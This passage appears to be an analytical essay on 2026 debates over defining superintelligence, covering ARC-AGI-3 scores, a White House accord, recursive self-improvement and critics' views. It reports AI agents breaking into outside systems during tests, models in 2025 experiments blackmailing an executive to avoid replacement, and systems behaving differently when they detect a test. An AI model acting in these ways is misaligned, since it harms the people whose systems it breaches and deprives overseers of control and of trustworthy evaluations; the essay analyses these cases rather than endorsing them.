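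None of these probabilities comes from counting past cases, so what happens next year will do little to confirm or refute most of them. Erdil's predictions are easier to check. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, and will control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence itself in 2027. On 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the military press, reported that experts thought that date possible.

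Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. She and Kokotajlo probably can't both be right about how near superintelligence is, but they may largely agree about what present models can do. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up its own development, so he thinks a system that is still poor at many human tasks could soon be followed by one that is good at them.

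### One model, two scores

In September a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 tested the term "AGI". The benchmark, the latest of the puzzle sets that began with Chollet's ARC, is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the best AI system scored half a per cent when the games came out in March 2026. On 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gave OpenAI's new model two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

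The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can still see of its earlier play. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness designed by OpenAI, with features for managing the model's context, the material it has in view. The Next Web stated the objection in the headline of its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026).

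These scores are a real example of the problem of the forgetful machine and its notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues do not count workarounds, so they would presumably find the lower figure more informative. Morris and colleagues do count them, and an employer who buys the model and the harness together gets a system that scores 99.9 per cent. A writer in ITWeb asked whether the intelligence lies "in the model alone, or in the arrangement making its performance possible". Both scores are correct, and people who want a single number have to answer that question first.

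OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. A test is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish a good system from a better one, so a system could saturate ARC-AGI-3 without being AGI. The business publication Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, disputed that Astra is AGI.

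ARC Prize and Marcus are entitled to treat failure on the test as evidence against a claim of AGI without accepting a pass as proof. A system that fails at games any person can work out lacks some part of general intelligence, but one that passes may still lack another part, such as the ability to learn a job over several months. It is reasonable to suspect sceptics of repeatedly changing their criteria only if they had said beforehand that a pass would be enough.

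### "Super Intelligence" by order

Until late September, people in Washington used "superintelligence" much as Bostrom did, for something in the future that might need a strategy. In a paper that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND advised the United States on how to keep its advantage "on an uncertain path to superintelligence", and recommended keeping every option open because nobody knows how the next phase will go.

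On 29 September Trump signed an order telling the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. He also asked for a proposed federal definition of the term within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints a White House statement saying that present technology far exceeds what people had in mind when they coined the older name, and that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) called the change an official rebranding.

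Critics had complained for a decade that the people who warned about superintelligence used the word before defining it. Trump's order likewise required agencies to adopt the name at once, with the definition due two months later.

The same day, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

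The accord's promises concern "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, so they do not depend on the wording of its title. The most specific promise is that these models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and an auditor can look for break-ins without a definition of superintelligence. The accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it, which a better definition would not change.

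After Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping, the United States also used the new name for talks with China, announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the United States, both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of it, but in its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments can warn each other about a runaway program under either name, but to negotiate a ban on superintelligence they would have to find out whether they mean the same thing by the word, and the United States would have to specify which of its own two meanings it is using.

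| Who uses the word | What it covers | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| American federal agencies | AI in general | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Tegmark's example | AIs that are together smarter than all of humanity | No |

It is easy to make bad arguments with a word that has two such different meanings. Someone can now say truthfully that super intelligence, as the order defines it, has been running in government offices without killing anybody, and wrongly conclude that superintelligence, a different kind of machine, is safe.

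Casar avoided the word "superintelligence" when he defended his bill in November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." This describes his fear far better than the word he avoided, but as a legal test it has the same flaw as the Future of Life Institute's definition, because proof that a system met it would come too late.

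### How much self-improvement is too much?

"Recursive self-improvement" was the year's most common technical term for what Good had called an intelligence explosion, and people used it in at least three senses. A critic of the warnings in the magazine Persuasion took it to mean programs that write better programs, and noted that computers have translated programs from one language into another since Fortran. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", where people still work alongside the machines. CBS described it as AI that improves "without human intervention".

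All three are reasonable to discuss, but it is a mistake to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. The example of Fortran does not show that a machine improving itself alone would be harmless, and a company whose model writes most of its code has not shown that it could do without its staff.

In his November essay Amodei proposed "speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement", but only the word "full" separates what he wants to forbid from what Anthropic already does. Hawking's "full artificial intelligence" had the same problem. Amodei's proposal also includes a more concrete measure, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year and a 90-day wait about four, but neither would limit how much each generation improves on the last. Officials could enforce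 the wait by checking dates once they had agreed which models are "powerful".

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but he still considered a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic also encourages others to race.

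The debate over whether an intelligence explosion is coming has turned into an argument about data. In September more than 20 researchers published a paper tentatively extrapolating that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as Exame reported in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. They measured progress by how long a task takes people, which avoids needing a unit of intelligence. Smith (2026) collects other evidence from both sides in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, and that each further unit of progress takes more effort. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal records and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the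 recent acceleration at the company.

These findings are compatible. In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows at the rate O/R, the effort divided by the difficulty. METR's guess concerns O, since Claude adds to the effort, while Garicano and Imas describe a rising R. An explosion requires O to outgrow R for a long time, and neither result shows whether it will. METR also relied on Anthropic's own index of ability and on data that outsiders cannot see, so readers cannot check much of its work.

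Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about, but Patel, whom he quotes, thinks it is. Patel argues that AI became superhuman at mathematics because machines can practise on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research also offers such problems. This is a better argument than saying that machines have grown more intelligent, because it explains why success should carry over from one field to another and where it might not, such as in diplomacy. A diplomat cannot practise ending the same war thousands of times.

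### Superintelligence "is arriving"

On 21 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The next day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the choices people make over the next year would have great consequences. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treats the hypothesis as proved, but Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports that mathematicians were still examining the proof.

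Common Dreams had to explain to its readers that Wang was not referring to Trump's term. Wang himself conflated the two terms a day later, when he praised Meta's part in the "SI Accords". Musk credited the proof to "super intelligence" as though it already existed.

Wang claimed that the gaps that keep models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field "are no longer intelligence". He said models still lack specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. For Wang, intelligence is something like the raw ability to solve hard problems, and a system can have plenty of it without being a superintelligence. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction about OpenAI's latest model, which he thought had "the intelligence" but had become less useful in many ways. Bostrom's definition does not allow this distinction, because a machine that cannot yet outperform people in a field does not exceed them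 there, whatever the reason.

Kelly said in 2017 that nobody can work out how cells age by thinking alone. Wang agrees that machines need experiments but treats these as routine work still to be done. That work may take a long time, since a trial of an anti-ageing drug takes years however clever the researcher is.

Wang also reasoned that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI can soon automate it. This assumes that a system able to solve a harder problem can also solve an easier one. Calculators are a counterexample, since they do arithmetic that people find hard but cannot do most tasks that people find easy. Wang also wrote that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb "a homework problem" beside the Riemann hypothesis. But the bomb destroyed two cities, while 167 years of work on the Riemann hypothesis had harmed nobody, which suggests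 that the difficulty of an intellectual feat is a poor guide to the power that comes with it.

Wang warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field" but gave no unit for the comparison. Hawking's earlier comparison with snails also lacked one. Wang's practical conclusion, that society should not be subject to a "handover" to AI, does not depend on such a unit. By 3 December, Mowshowitz had used the word "handover" in the title of his newsletter, and OpenAI had published a post saying that people must remain in control of the future.

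"Handover" describes people giving up power, regardless of how intelligent the recipient is. A town that lets a program decide who gets housing, with no official able to overrule it, has handed over power even if the program is stupid. This makes the word useful, but it also makes opposition to handover easy to agree with. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Mowshowitz wrote that "handover is not the plan" is not itself a plan, because once a superintelligence exists the pressure to let it decide will be very strong.

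### Break-ins without a superintelligence

During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations. An AI agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of steps by itself. Hardly anyone except the White House called these agents superintelligent.

Some people think this makes the definition less necessary. If a system can do harm while completing a task, its owners need to prevent that, whatever they call it. The agents lacked most of the abilities in Bostrom's definition, yet they used unauthorised means because those means served the task, as his theory had predicted far more capable machines would. Companies can investigate this behaviour, and governments can regulate it, without mentioning superintelligence. Business Today makes the same point about drones and attacks on hospitals. The July letter and the promises in the accord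 also do not use the word.

Others think the incidents reveal something about security but very little about whether anyone could stop a superintelligent machine. The ITWeb columnist argues that they do not establish superintelligence and may be the result of excessive permissions, exposed passwords and careless supervision. He dislikes the phrase "gone rogue" because people gave these systems their access. On this view, the old argument was about a machine that nobody can stop, and the companies were able to stop these systems.

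Each answer is right about a different claim. Rules against break-ins can be written without defining superintelligence, and the year's events make them more urgent. The argument that AI would cause human extinction still needs a description of a machine that could overpower everyone who resists, and contained break-ins don't provide one, however many there are. The incidents do support a modest form of the argument's step about instrumental goals. A sceptic can no longer say, as one could before 2026, that only a machine in a thought experiment would break into somebody else's computers to do better at its task.

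People who know the field well disagree about how far current AI is from superintelligence. Business Today reports that one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with anything like its present capabilities, while another notes that some developments once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further than either and wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". She thinks the danger is the people who control the technology. The most famous warnings in 2014 came from physicists, but her dissent shows that physicists disagree on the question.

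### Critics who still ask what intelligence means

The complaint about undefined terms has persisted through several generations of AI systems. Notes from the Circus expresses weariness with podcasts on which a guest explains what will happen when something is vastly more intelligent than we are, before anyone has defined intelligence. The guest usually compares us to animals at the mercy of humans. The essay traces this comparison to a 2015 interview in which Bostrom said that the fate of gorillas depends on what people do. As the essay says, the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness without showing which abilities would put us in the same position.

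The essay is fairer to the other side than most. It contrasts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills with Bostrom's definition of it as skill at finding means to ends. It accepts both as proposals that a reader can examine, and asks only that speakers say which one they are using. The essay also separates two senses of "goal". In engineering, a system has a goal if it selects actions that lead to an outcome. A person who has a goal also cares about the outcome. A program that resists being switched off has a goal in the engineering sense, but this doesn't show that it fears death.

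Searle drew a similar distinction and concluded that machines would not set out to harm us. This critic does not draw that conclusion, and writes that a machine can do harm without caring about the future. The critic demands evidence that a particular model has a stable aim which it pursues as circumstances change. The essay discusses experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic put models into a fictional company, and some of them tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, though nobody had told them to. But the researchers had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, and could not tell whether they were protecting themselves or trying to protect the company. The critic is right that this is a finding about behaviour under stated conditions, and that it does not predict when humans might go extinct.

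The Persuasion critic goes further, arguing that intelligence is a subjective judgement like beauty or virtue, and that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". His best example is the bar exam. A machine can pass it largely by recalling the law, and lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, so a pass is weak evidence that the machine could practise law.

That is an objection to a bad test, and it suggests the better test of giving the machine a lawyer's work. He is less convincing when he concludes that no comparison is possible. People argue about beauty, but nobody needs a theory of beauty to see that a machine has found a security flaw the engineers missed. He also argues, much as Benthall did in 2015, that self-improvement must level off, but it could still do so far above human level.

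### Häggström and Bostrom now

In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Olle Häggström (2026) defines intelligence as "nothing more than" the ability to predict and plan flexibly and efficiently so as to achieve given goals, "whatever those goals may be". He had given Müller and Cannon essentially the same answer in 2021, but his estimate of how much time is left has changed. In 2013 he called himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He now cites forecasters who think that AI may replace human AI researchers within a few years, after which superintelligence could follow in months, and he ranks AI as the greatest single risk of the rest of the decade.

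He also concedes that language models now know a great deal about human values. It therefore no longer makes sense to imagine a paperclip machine that has never heard of kindness. He replies that knowing our values is different from acting on them. He used the same distinction against AlphaGo+++, and it now applies to products that anyone can question. The models' knowledge may still make alignment easier, since a developer no longer has to begin by explaining what people care about.

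Häggström thinks legislators should intervene urgently. He argues that superintelligence does not exist yet, so people can still choose not to build it, and he objects to calling this politically impossible before anyone has tried.

Coverage of Bostrom's recent interviews shows that the press can still exaggerate careful statements. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* reports that he believes AI agents have become sentient, but it quotes him as saying only that it is "not impossible" that some current systems have "various forms and degrees of consciousness". He was more definite about self-awareness, by which he meant that systems can often tell a test from real use. He said their written reasoning shows them considering this and sometimes deciding to behave differently for strategic reasons.

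Bostrom's observation that some systems write down their intention to act differently in a test bears on the "treacherous turn" of his 2014 book, in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to. Danaher had objected that such a machine would leave us no evidence. These systems do leave some, at least while they keep writing their intentions down. The Persuasion critic regards the same written reasoning as proof that computers are now more transparent than ever, but Bostrom's observation suggests that what people read there is not always reassuring.

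He also told NDTV that today's systems discuss moral philosophy better than many philosophers, but asked whether the systems are motivated to do what they conclude is right. A clever psychopath may have read all the books and still not care. In 2012 Bostrom had to imagine an agent that reasons well about morality and is unmoved by it. Researchers can now try to find out whether existing systems are like that, although a system that behaves well in conversation may only have learned what its makers reward.

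Bostrom sounds less gloomy than his readers might expect. In Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, Bostrom says that alignment is far from solved and the risk remains considerable, but that events have gone better than one might have feared. Systems close to human level already exist, and they speak naturally and understand our concepts. Because they have improved year by year, people have found it easier to take superintelligence seriously. A discovery that suddenly led to superintelligence would have left much less time to prepare.
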